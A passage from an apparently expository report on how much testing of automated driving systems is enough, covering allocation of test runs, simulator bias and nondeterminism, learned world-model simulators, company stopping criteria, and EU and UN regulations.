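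So neither strategy wins in general, which is also what Zhao and colleagues conclude. A tester who doesn't know where the fault is can mix them. The last column here assumes that the rare and the common category are equally likely to contain it:

| How the 10,000 runs are divided | Risk left, fault in the rare category | Risk left, fault in the common category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 37% | 37% | 37% |
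| In proportion to each category's share of driving | 35% | 37% | 36% |
| Equally between categories | 0.003% | 98% | 49% |
| Half random, half equally | 0.3% | 60% | 30% |
| 80% random, 20% equally | 5% | 45% | 25% |

The mixtures do better on average because the first few runs in the rare category provide most of the gain. Twenty runs there have an 88% chance of finding the fault, and the next 80 add little. Proportional allocation improves slightly on random sampling and takes almost no extra effort. In this model it never does worse, wherever the fault is, provided that the runs within each category follow the operational distribution.

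The cost of each run matters too. For small probabilities, Frankl and colleagues show that targeted testing is better when

*d* × *T*_D > *q* × *T*_R,

where *T*_D and *T*_R are the numbers of targeted and random runs that the same money buys. Suppose a search finds the fault with probability 1 in 1,000 per run, ten times better than a random draw. If each of its runs costs five times as much, the search is still worth it. At twenty times the cost it isn't. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* raises the same issue for software tools in general, since more analysis produces better tests but takes time away from running them.

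The model optimistically assumes that the software has only one fault, that the oracle detects every failure, that every repair works and adds no new fault, and that the same input always gives the same result. Real driving software has more than one fault, and the other assumptions all fail at times.

### Finding more faults without getting safer

When a program has several faults, the tests that find the most failures may not be the ones that reduce the risk most. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one fault that causes failures in 1% of uses and five that each cause failures in 0.1%. The total failure rate is 1.5%, the target is 1%, and the budget is six tests.

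One tester aims a single test at each fault, with a 50% chance of finding each of the five small ones and a 1% chance of finding the large one. This tester finds at least one fault 97% of the time but reaches the target only 4% of the time, because reaching it requires finding either the large fault or all five small ones. A tester who runs six random tests finds a fault only 9% of the time but reaches the target 6% of the time. The targeted tests leave a slightly lower average failure rate, 1.24% against 1.44%, so the better choice depends on whether the tester wants to lower the average or reach the target.

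The better strategy can also change during a campaign. In another of their examples, one fault has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 19 others have 1 in 10,000 each. Targeted tests are good at finding the large fault and almost useless for the rest:

| Tests run | Failures per 1,000 uses after random tests and repair | Failures per 1,000 uses after targeted tests and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
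| 400 | 2.50 | 2.26 |
| 1,318 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 1.90 |

The targeted tests remove the large fault early and then achieve almost nothing. A tester can't predict the crossover because it depends on undiscovered faults. Frankl and colleagues therefore suggest using different strategies in different phases.

### Why passing one test per category proves little

Partition testing splits the possible inputs into categories and tests each one, and scenario-based testing is largely a form of it. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) simulated programs with randomly placed faults and compared partition tests with the same number of random ones. Across many variations on a model from an earlier study, random testing was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. The earlier study had found that 32 random tests were as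 effective as 25 partition tests, so random testing needs only about a quarter less effort per test to match partition testing for the same total effort.

Partition testing did clearly better when some categories were small and had a high failure rate. It mattered much less whether all the inputs in a category behaved alike, although most testers aim for that when they draw the boundaries. Categories therefore help if the tester already suspects where the faults are.

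Hamlet and Taylor therefore propose "suspicion testing", which gives extra tests to the parts of a program most likely to be wrong. Their examples include code written by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before and code that changed late in the project. For an ADS, this could mean extra merging scenarios after engineers have rewritten the merging software.

If a program passes one test in each of 100 categories, we can be highly confident only that it fails less than about once in 25 uses. Choosing better categories can't make up for running too few tests. Hamlet and Taylor are particularly suspicious of release tests that developers assemble from old debugging tests. Those tests target faults that engineers have already repaired, so passing them shows little about other faults.

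### Rare faults that matter

Those who favor dividing the budget by how often scenarios occur usually cite the IBM study mentioned at the start, in which Adams found that most faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents as many failures as removing a thousand 5,000-year faults, and random testing tends to find the five-year fault first. Zhao and colleagues warn that a search for unusual scenarios could use its whole budget on 5,000-year faults.

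For vehicles, though, 5,000 years between failures is not very long. One failure in that time, about 44 million hours, is a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the failure were a serious crash, this one fault would exceed the 10⁻⁸ per hour that Li and colleagues consider acceptable for the whole system. A fleet of 5,000 vehicles driving day and night would have this failure about once a year, and with a hundred such faults it would have about two failures a week.

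The other reply is that failures differ in severity. Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure, but note that testers could apply these results to each level of severity separately. Suppose one fault makes the vehicle stop unnecessarily in 1 of 10,000 scenarios, and another makes it hit a pedestrian in 1 of 10 million. If an assessor considers the collision 10,000 times as bad, the rarer fault accounts for ten times as much harm. Yet 10,000 random runs have a 63% chance of finding the unnecessary stop and a 0.1% chance of finding the collision. A search that triggers the collision fault in 1 of 1,000 runs would almost certainly find it within 5,000 runs.

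Hamlet and Taylor accept this despite their criticism, writing that partition testing is the only way to attack catastrophic failures too infrequent to turn up by chance. The categories could come, for instance, from a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could lead to an accident. This seems right to me as a reason to search, but the search only works if someone has thought of the danger. Searching in the wrong place finds the pedestrian fault no more often than random driving does.

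### Choosing runs with a combined score

Cui and colleagues' method, WM-Cov, tries to balance these aims in one number. It is meant for simulators that generate traffic or images with AI, which produce many dangerous-looking runs of doubtful value. Some of their failures are artefacts, meaning that the simulator caused them, as when a vehicle makes an emergency stop because of a broken edge in the map. WM-Cov gives each run the score

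β_r*R* + β_q*Q* + β_c Δ*C* − β_m*M* − β_a*A*,

where *R* is how risky the run was, *Q* how realistic, Δ*C* how much new coverage it adds, *M* how much it repeats runs already chosen, and *A* how likely it is to be an artefact. The βs are weights that the tester sets. The program picks the run with the highest score, updates the scores and picks again until it has used up the budget.

Cui and colleagues compared this with five simpler rules, each choosing 100 runs. One pool contained 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, 690 of them artefacts. The other was a mixture they had put together to resemble the output of an AI simulator:

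| Rule | Traffic simulator: coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid | Mixed pool: coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 15 | 55 | 47% | 71 | 7 |
| Scenario tags | 24% | 17 | 58 | 51% | 60 | 8 |
| Highest risk | 9% | 100 | 0 | 41% | 61 | 25 |
| Highest realism | 15% | 100 | 0 | 32% | 70 | 0 |
| Most new coverage | 24% | 17 | 58 | 51% | 47 | 2 |
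| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 | 49% | 76 | 0 |

WM-Cov came close to the best coverage in both pools without choosing any artefacts. When Cui and colleagues raised the share of artefact-like runs in a pool from 10% to 55%, the number of artefacts chosen by the highest-risk rule rose from about 26 to 67, while WM-Cov still chose none. WM-Cov also met their stopping rule after 66 runs, compared with 109 for the coverage rule.

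The zeros are less impressive than they look because the score already heavily penalises runs labelled as artefacts. The labels are also uncertain. In a check of 141 runs, two sets of labels agreed on which runs were artefacts but matched only 41% of the time overall, mostly because of disagreement about what counts as a duplicate. Duplicates matter because the counts for the traffic simulator suggest that all its valid failures were collisions with a vehicle or a pedestrian, so 99 of them could come from very few faults.

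The method also chose among runs that had already been simulated, so it reduces the time engineers spend reviewing results but not the amount of simulation. The experiments don't show how well the score would work for choosing which scenario to run next. The score doesn't account for how often a scenario occurs in traffic, so it can't distinguish a fault expected once every five years from one expected once every 5,000 years.

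### Rules for dividing the runs

Frankl and colleagues expect the best method to differ between organisations, projects and stages of a project, so no single split is correct. The repair model still supports some rules of thumb. A developer with 10,000 runs for one version might use 6,000 for random sampling, 3,000 for searching and 1,000 for regression tests, which check that old faults have not come back.

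The developer estimates the failure rate from the random share. If all 6,000 runs pass, the pfs is below about 1 in 2,000 with 95% confidence, compared with 1 in 3,300 for the full 10,000. Both bounds are far too weak for a release, so when testing an early version the developer loses little by using the other 4,000 runs elsewhere, and could divert more. Close to release, the random share should grow, and the developer should run it after the repairs, because a repair made halfway through means starting the count again. The developer can draw these runs in proportion to each category's share of driving and still use the zero-failure bound.

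The search share should go first to categories where a failure would be severe or where engineers have just changed the software. Ge and colleagues point out that it is hard to both find critical scenarios quickly and cover the whole space, so a developer may want to reserve some of the 3,000 runs for scenarios unlike any tested before. They also note that the difficult scenarios change when the vehicle's abilities change, so last month's search results are a reasonable place to start but don't reliably show where the new version will fail.

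The regression share tends to grow. If each version adds 50 past failures to the suite and the tester runs each one three times, the suite needs 3,000 runs after 20 versions, three times its allowance. Most of those failures may be near-copies, like the 52 DoppelTest crashes that included only four distinct ones, so keeping one or two scenarios per fault saves many runs. Changing the scenarios' values slightly each time makes it harder for engineers to fix only the exact case in the file.

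To adjust the shares, a developer needs to record which faults each share finds, how often each fault would occur in traffic, how severe it is, and how much computing time it took to find. Frankl and colleagues recommend that large organisations compare their targeted tests with random ones in this way instead of trusting the testers' judgement. If the targeted search keeps finding faults that are both rare and harmless, its runs would be more useful in the random share.

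## How simulator errors limit what more runs can show

If all 6,000 random runs in the last example pass, the bound of 1 in 2,000 applies to a simulated vehicle in simulated traffic. It can be applied to real roads only if the vehicle fails about as often there as in the simulator. A simulator can also generate scenarios that don't occur in real traffic and leave out some that do.

Running the same simulator for longer produces more impossible events and still misses the real ones it can't simulate. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, show a car in the CARLA simulator passing through a street barrier because of a software bug. In the interviews for *In the Driver's Seat*, engineers said that simplified scenes may leave out objects or effects that become important in real operation.

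### Three parts of the error

Let *s* be the true failure rate in the simulator and *r* the true rate on the road. A tester knows neither, and has only an estimate of each, *ŝ* and *r̂*, from a limited number of runs. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the two estimates into three parts:

*ŝ* − *r̂* = (*ŝ* − *s*) + (*s* − *r*) + (*r* − *r̂*).

| Part | Name | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
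| *ŝ* − *s* | Simulated sampling error | More simulated runs |
| *s* − *r* | Simulator bias | A better simulator |
| *r* − *r̂* | Real-world sampling error | More driving on the road |

More simulated runs reduce only the sampling error in the simulator's estimate. They don't reduce the simulator's bias or the sampling error in the road data, and these errors can cancel out when the two estimates are compared. If the simulator's failure rate is one percentage point too low, and the road sample's rate happens to be one point too low as well, the estimates match even though both are wrong.

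### Testing whether the simulator agrees with the road

Zhao and colleagues propose an agreement test. The tester chooses a tolerance and a probability, and the simulator passes if the two estimates have at least that probability of differing by no more than the tolerance. In their made-up example, a "failure" is a near miss, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required probability is 0.95.

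The vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable scenarios in the simulator (2.25%), a difference of 1.15 points. The standard errors are 0.81 points for the road and 0.33 for the simulator, which combine to √(0.81² + 0.33²) = 0.88. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution again, the probability of agreement is

Φ((2 + 1.15) / 0.88) − Φ((−2 + 1.15) / 0.88) = 0.83.

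In other words, if the true rates differed by 1.15 points and someone repeated both sets of tests many times, the estimates would be within 2 points of each other 83% of the time. The simulator fails the test. The tester doubles the number of simulated runs, fails again, and then improves the simulator:

| Attempt | Simulated runs | Near misses | Simulated rate | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
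| First | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 0.83 |
| Twice as many runs | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 0.91 |
| Improved simulator | 2,000 | 58 | 2.90% | just over 0.95 |

The probability rose in the second attempt mainly because the additional runs happened to contain more near misses, which makes extra runs look more useful than they are. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 0.84, and infinitely many runs would have raised it only to 0.85. But with both rates unchanged, about 2,100 road scenarios instead of 500 would have been enough for the original simulator to pass.

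The tester now runs the improved simulator 50,000 times and sees 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83%. The 95% interval, from 2.685% to 2.975%, is for the simulator's own failure rate. The interval from the 500 road scenarios is still about 1.8% to 5.0%, which is 11 times as wide, and another million simulated runs would not narrow it.

Repeated attempts can also fit the simulator to chance features of the road sample, because the tester compares every version with the same 500 scenarios. If the true near-miss rate on the road is 2.3%, which these data allow, the original simulator was almost exactly right and the changes made it worse. A fresh road sample would help to reveal this. Zhao and colleagues also note that failures can be very different even when their rates are similar. The simulator would pass even if all its near misses happened at merges and all those on the road happened in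 rain.

### When real failures are too rare to compare

Near misses, at 3.4%, are common enough to count. But if the failure of interest is a crash, and the vehicle crashes in 1 of 100,000 scenarios, a sample of 500 road scenarios has a 99.5% chance of containing no crash. If the simulated runs contain none either, both estimates and both calculated standard errors are zero. The formula then gives perfect agreement, even for a simulator in which the vehicle could never crash.

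The tolerance is also far too wide for rare events. If the real crash rate were 0.001%, a simulator with a rate of 1% would be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but it would still be within 2 percentage points of the real rate and would probably pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation breaks down for rare failures and that relative error often matters more in real safety cases. They consider a failed test good evidence that something is wrong with the simulator or the road sample, but they don't take a pass as proof that the simulator is accurate. Proving that requires additional evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built it. Zhao and colleagues leave the method for combining this evidence with test results to future work.

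Measuring a crash rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, or about 9.6 million road scenarios. A developer with that much road data on the current version could estimate that version's crash rate without a simulator. The simulator could still save work on later versions, but only if its bias stayed about the same when the software changed.

The direction of the bias also matters, because a hazard the simulator misses can kill someone, while a simulated failure that could never happen on the road wastes engineers' time. The agreement test treats errors in both directions the same, which Zhao and colleagues list as something to improve.

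### Using simulated runs to correct a road sample

Simulated runs can make an estimate of road performance more precise if the tester pairs some of them with real drives. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, take *n* drives from the road, rerun each one in a simulator, and add *k* runs that exist only in the simulator. Their estimate is

road average + β × (average of the extra simulated runs − average of the paired simulated runs).

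If the simulator shows that the drives in the road sample were easier than usual, the second term corrects for that. The factor β depends on how closely the simulated and real results vary together. A constant error, such as making every distance a metre too long, cancels out because it affects both simulated averages equally.

With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(*F*) / *n*) × (1 − ρ² × *k* / (*k* + *n*)),

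where *F* is the result on the road and ρ is the correlation between paired results. As *k* grows, the variance falls towards (1 − ρ²) times what the road drives alone would give. With a correlation of 0.9, unlimited simulation can remove at most 81% of the variance, and with a correlation of 0.43 it can remove only 18%.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a simulator that reconstructs real drives from sensor recordings. For the closest distance to another vehicle at junctions, the correlation between simulated and real values was 0.995. Adding 781 simulated runs to 138 paired drives reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%, and matching that precision with road driving alone would have taken 807 drives. On a four-legged robot, where the correlation between simulated and real tracking errors was only 0.07, 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. A neural network that learned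 to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's command raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it used up some of the paired runs.

The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues leave its extension to rare, severe outcomes to future work. If none of the road drives contains a crash, they all have the same crash outcome, so simulated crashes cannot correlate with it. The method also assumes that all the drives are random samples from the conditions of use, but real test data often contain too many difficult situations.

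### Where simulator bias comes from

Sensors are the hardest part to simulate. The engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* cited materials, reflections, shadows and lighting as difficulties, and said that errors in perception can carry over into planning. They also said that some errors arise outside the simulator, because a neural network can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the vehicle's computer, and may respond more slowly there.

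An error in a simulator's vehicle physics can make a crash count as a pass. At 110 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 58 metres, and one that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 78. If the simulator assumes 8 m/s² but a wet road allows only 6, it underestimates every emergency stop from that speed by 20 metres.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a detailed simulator and a simple one that gave the driving software exact object positions or used simpler vehicle movement. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one research driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX.

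The 78.5% agreement rate overstates how well the two simulators agree on failures, because most of it came from easy scenarios that passed in both. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both. The paper's figures conflict on whether the simple simulator missed failures more often than it reported false ones, but its searches for dangerous cut-ins gave clear results. Searches in the simple simulator ran 612 scenarios on average and found none that failed when repeated in the detailed one. Searches in the detailed simulator ran 320 scenarios and found 129 failures.

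Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which scenarios the two simulators would agree on, and used the simple simulator only for those. This found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. But when they took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the pedestrian-braking scenarios and 16% of the motorway scenarios failed. All these comparisons are between simulators, so they show how much simplification matters but not how much the detailed simulator differs from real driving.

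Other road users are a third source of bias. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes to a stop from 110 km/h because of a shadow, with another car 20 metres behind. If both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the distance the second car covers before its driver reacts. A simulated driver who reacts in 0.4 seconds covers 12 metres and stops in time, but a real driver who takes one second covers 31 metres and crashes. The simulator would record the unnecessary braking as harmless.

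In the *Sim2Val* experiments, Luo and colleagues measured how much the traffic model matters by comparing low-compute simulations, in which other cars followed fixed paths, with simulations in which those cars reacted. The correlation between the two was only about 0.43 for whether the time to collision fell below 1 second at junctions. As before, both sides of the comparison are simulated, and the reactive drivers may behave unlike real ones.

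Running each scenario in several simulators can reveal some of these errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows lane-keeping software that failed in two simulators, Donkey and BeamNG, but passed on the same road in a third, Udacity. The disagreement is a useful warning, but the majority result does not establish what would happen on a real road. If none of the simulators models low sun correctly, they can all give the same wrong result.

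### When identical runs end differently

Simulators often include deliberate randomness, for instance when a simulated driver chooses between braking and changing lanes. The tester can repeat such a run exactly by fixing the random seed, the number used to generate the random choices. Unintended variation is harder to control. The CARLA simulator uses a game engine that performs many calculations in parallel, in an order that can change between runs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated CARLA runs with the same starting conditions and events diverged significantly.

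Small differences can change the verdict. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn ran each of 128 CARLA scenarios ten times, with driving software whose own randomness they considered under control. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number or type of violations changed between repeats. At one junction where the ego vehicle met a red car, four repeats ended in four ways:

- the two cars blocked each other;
- the ego vehicle got through safely;
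- it hit the red car;
- it blocked the junction, then tried to drive through and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

A later study by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a newer version of CARLA and found inconsistent results in 43.6% of 220 scenarios. "No collisions with other vehicles" was one of the requirements most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were inconsistent, but the scenarios and the driving system also differed from those used in CARLA. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported inconsistent results in 1% to 5% of an earlier set of simulated tests, depending on the definition of a failure. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing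 Autonomous Driving Systems*, found the problem common across two simulators and five test setups.

The 31.3% figure could be too high or too low as a measure of unreliable verdicts. It includes scenarios in which the vehicle ran one red light in some repeats and two in others, even though it failed every time. But ten repeats can miss a scenario that fails only rarely. The driving software can also add to the variation, as with the autopilots that responded differently when a test started halfway through.

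When engineers estimate a failure rate, this variation is mostly sampling error and averages out over many independent runs. It is a bigger problem when they check a repair, because a scenario that fails only sometimes can pass a few repeat runs even if the repair did nothing. A tester quoted in *In the Driver's Seat* described critical failures that occurred only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions. The paper's interviewees knew of no effective general solution.

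A simulator can be perfectly repeatable and still be biased. MetaDrive repeats its runs almost exactly, but its scenarios contain no pedestrians or cyclists, so its consistent results apply to a simpler problem than real driving.

### Simulators that generate the world

The newest simulators are learned world models, neural networks that generate driving scenes. The network takes the recent images and the vehicle's latest action and produces the next images. The ADS then chooses its next action from those images, and the cycle repeats. Because the network has learned from recordings how scenes look and change, nobody has to build each object by hand or write a rule for each driver.

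Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a general model of this kind. NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, a conference talk summary, describes it as running in real time at 24 frames a second and staying consistent for minutes. A user can change the scene with a text prompt while it runs. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a driving simulator built on Genie 3. Waymo trained the model further to produce laser scanner (lidar) data as well as camera images, so the driving software receives input from both types of sensor.

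Engineers can control Waymo's model by changing the ego vehicle's actions, by rearranging the road layout, signals and other road users, or by describing the weather and time of day in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo vehicle's sensors would have recorded.

World models can simulate scenarios that older simulators cannot. A simulator that reconstructs a recorded drive has images only from places near the original route, so its rendering breaks down if the ADS steers far from that route. Waymo's world model generates the missing views. The company also showed simulated scenes that its fleet had never recorded, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture.

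But the network fills in a scene with a plausible guess, and a parked van might really have hidden a child, a bicycle or nothing. Waymo's announcement includes many demonstrations but no measurement of how closely the vehicle's failure rate in generated scenes matches its rate on the road. Waymo also says that long simulations are harder to keep stable, although a more efficient version of the model can run longer scenes.

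Generated scenes can also contain artefacts that look like failures of the ADS. For instance, a car may appear in the lane from one frame to the next, and the ADS brakes hard. The scene may also differ from what the tester asked for. Cui and colleagues give the example of a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night that produces a daytime scene with only vehicles.

Simulator errors that cause false passes are more dangerous than those that cause false failures. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a van and the network generating the scene fails to show them emerging on the other side. The ADS passes because the hazard has disappeared, and a tester who reviews only the failed runs will never notice the error.

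Simulators produce too many runs for people to check manually. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles and describes an AI "Critic" that looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. The Critic can review far more runs than people can, but the assessment then depends on the accuracy of both the Critic and the world model.

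*In the Driver's Seat* concludes that world models do not solve the problem of evidence, because their value for testing still depends on fidelity, control and reliability. Developers can check a world model in familiar situations by starting from a recorded drive and comparing how the automated driving system (ADS) behaves in the generated version with what it did on the road. Waymo cannot make this comparison for its simulated encounter with an elephant, because it has no such recording from its own fleet, and nobody knows how often such encounters occur. A simulated crash with the elephant could still help engineers find a real fault, but a thousand safe simulated encounters would add almost nothing to an estimate of the ADS's failure rate on the road.

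## How developers and regulators decide that testing is enough

Even when a team has a coverage percentage or a bound on the failure rate, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to stop testing. Both companies and regulators leave much of that decision to judgement.

### How companies decide to stop

For *In the Driver's Seat*, which appeared in July 2026, researchers interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each. Six of the companies had more than 10,000 employees. The interviewees described several grounds for ending a stage of testing or releasing a system:

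| Ground for stopping | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The results meet requirements that the team set before the campaign |
| Measures | Performance and coverage figures suggest that more tests aren't needed |
| Data saturation | The team has enough driving data, and the vehicle keeps behaving as expected as the mileage grows |
| Mileage targets | The release happens in phases, each with its own target |
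| Benchmarks | The system passes the certification scenarios, or compares well with human drivers |
| Experience | Engineers decide when the boundary between enough and too little is unclear |
| Time and resources | The schedule, the equipment or the money runs out |

The companies combine these grounds, and the study found no universal threshold. Setting requirements in advance prevents a team from changing them after seeing the results. But the value of requiring a system to pass every scenario on a list depends on the quality of the list.

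Data saturation supports only a weak claim. If a vehicle drives a million miles and does nothing unexpected, the zero-failure bound rules out only unexpected behavior that occurs more often than about once in 330,000 miles. Human drivers in the US have a reported injury about once in 1.3 million miles, so a fleet's data could look saturated long before they contain much information about injuries. One of the two interviewees who described this criterion also stressed how hard it is to know when there is enough road data.

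Two interviewees said they rely partly on experience when the measures are unclear. This can be sensible, since an engineer may know that the merging software is new and needs more tests than the coverage figure suggests, but an outsider can't check that judgment. Two others said that time and resources influence how much they test, and that these limits can force a team to accept known weaknesses. The team then stops testing when its budget runs out, whatever coverage figure it reports.

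One interviewee's company organises its evidence in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that links a safety claim to the arguments and test results that support it. The diagram makes gaps easier to see, but the company still has to define "safe enough" in the top-level claim, which the interviewee found difficult. None of the nine interviewees reported an established method for judging when scenario coverage is sufficient.

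The sample is small, and seven of the nine came through the researchers' contacts. None was based in the United States, where Waymo runs its robotaxis, so the largest driverless fleets may use methods the study did not cover.

### What research offers them

*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) looked for published answers to the questions that practitioners at one large carmaker most wanted answered. Four practitioners proposed twelve questions, and five rated them from 1 to 5. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4, were how a system's architecture should change the way developers test it and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. The question of how to handle an infinite space of scenarios scored only 3.2. With five raters the exact order means little, but all three questions about end-to-end systems scored at least 4.

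The researchers searched four databases, screened 1,389 papers and kept 17. Sixteen were about generating critical scenarios. Only one addressed completeness, by selecting recorded scenarios for each driving skill and generating plausible variations. The practitioners found it relevant, but they still had no way to choose a coverage target, know what level is achievable, measure coverage meaningfully or relate it to safety. The search covered only work explicitly about end-to-end systems, so it left out most of the coverage research described earlier, but those older methods don't solve these four problems either.

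The workshops also revealed that many of the company's scenarios were recorded logs that its tools could not freely change, so it could not use some search methods. The practitioners had seen the perception software partly or entirely miss pedestrians whose clothing blended into the background. A coverage grid would need a parameter for clothing colour to include such cases.

### What the standards require

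A testing rule can set a list of scenarios, a coverage level or a risk target, or it can require the developer to argue that the evidence is good enough. Most current rules rely mainly on such an argument, called a safety case. It consists of claims about a system's safety in a stated use, with the reasoning and evidence for each.

| Document | Scenarios | Coverage level | Risk target | Simulation |
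|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The developer chooses them | None | The developer argues for one | Can support the safety case |
| ISO 21448 | The developer identifies them | None | The developer sets acceptance criteria | Can be used alongside vehicle tests |
| ISO 34502 and ISO 34505 | A method for deriving and evaluating them | None | ISO 34502 uses a careful human driver as a reference | One of several test environments |
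| EU rules | A minimum set, to which the manufacturer adds | None | No more risk than comparable manual driving | Needs a credible toolchain and can't replace required physical tests |
| UN rules | The manufacturer chooses and explains them | The manufacturer sets one and an assessor reviews it | No "unreasonable risk", without a number | Needs a credible toolchain and counts together with track and road tests |

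UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) reports that many people in industry, research and government want simulation to play a larger part in such safety cases, as a supplement to physical tests.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to detect a car in low sun. The developer has to show that the risk is acceptable both from hazardous scenarios it knows about and from those nobody has identified yet. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation is useful for showing that a system copes with conditions known to trigger these hazards but less suitable for arguing that it can cope with unknown ones, and some vehicle tests will always be necessary.

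ISO 34502 describes a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation. A newer companion standard covers scenario evaluation and test case generation, and was published on 30 June 2025 according to BSI's listing, *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025). The two standards help companies describe their work in the same way, but two developers could follow them and still stop testing at very different points.

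### European rules

The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. It also gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating that rate with the zero-failure bound would take 30 million hours of driving, so manufacturers have to support the claim with other evidence. Because the definition covers only the overall level of risk, a vehicle could satisfy the regulation's standard while handling one kind of situation worse than people do.

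The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) goes further towards a fixed list of tests, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. It lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for this use. The listed tests include stopping for an object in eight places, such as behind a bend, on a ramp or in the middle of a parking space. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can ask for more scenarios.

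The parking rules also remove the general cut-in rule's exemption for crashes that braking could not have prevented. A self-parking car has to avoid every collision in its direction of travel. At 30 km/h it needs about 8 metres to stop under the braking assumptions used earlier, so it has to slow down wherever a person could step out closer than that. This deals with the earlier problem of the child behind the parked vans.

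Even this list depends on the manufacturer, which specifies the size of the test object. The regulation calls this object the "smallest relevant object" and defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If the manufacturer specifies a standing child, the listed tests won't show whether the car also stops for a crouching child.

### The new UN rules

The UN forum approved the rules in June 2026 as two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also involves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

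Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. The requirements are general. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision. Simulation results count if the manufacturer can show that its tools are credible and that it understands their limits. UN News reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

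Regulation No. 185 requires evidence of coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's main provisions and gives January 2027 as the date it takes effect. The manufacturer must explain how it chose scenarios to provide "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and which methods, metrics and targets it used. An assessor then checks whether the simulated, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case.

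Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise these provisions. Its claim that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation seems too strong, since road tests are one of the three kinds of evidence the assessor has to consider. Under the quoted text, the manufacturer sets the target. As the example of the 1,024 pedestrian runs showed, the score depends heavily on the counting method, so the assessor needs to review the bins as well as the percentage.

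In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on deciding whether testing is enough. As GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises it, an assessor can judge coverage by the operating environment, the vehicle's driving skills, the types of scenario, compliance with traffic rules, and how these depend on each other. According to a footnote, none of the four is enough alone.

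A related proposal concerns tests of the fallback response, which is what the system does when it can't continue normally. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, the revised text no longer mentions the number of users or statistical methods for choosing a sample size, and it encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose and how many they ran. This gives manufacturers flexibility across different uses but makes it harder for an assessor to reject a small sample.

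Under guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors reviewing a manufacturer's results can request more evidence and vary the starting conditions or parameter ranges of tested scenarios, including at the boundary of the ODD. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also let them run their own confirmatory tests in a simulator. Such tests can reveal that software works only for the exact cases in the manufacturer's files, but they can't establish a low failure rate, because even 50 random variations without a failure rule out only a rate above about 6%.

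The details are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs lists a first workshop, on 15 October 2026, about applying the two texts. It was meant to produce recommendations and proposed amendments.

### China and the United States

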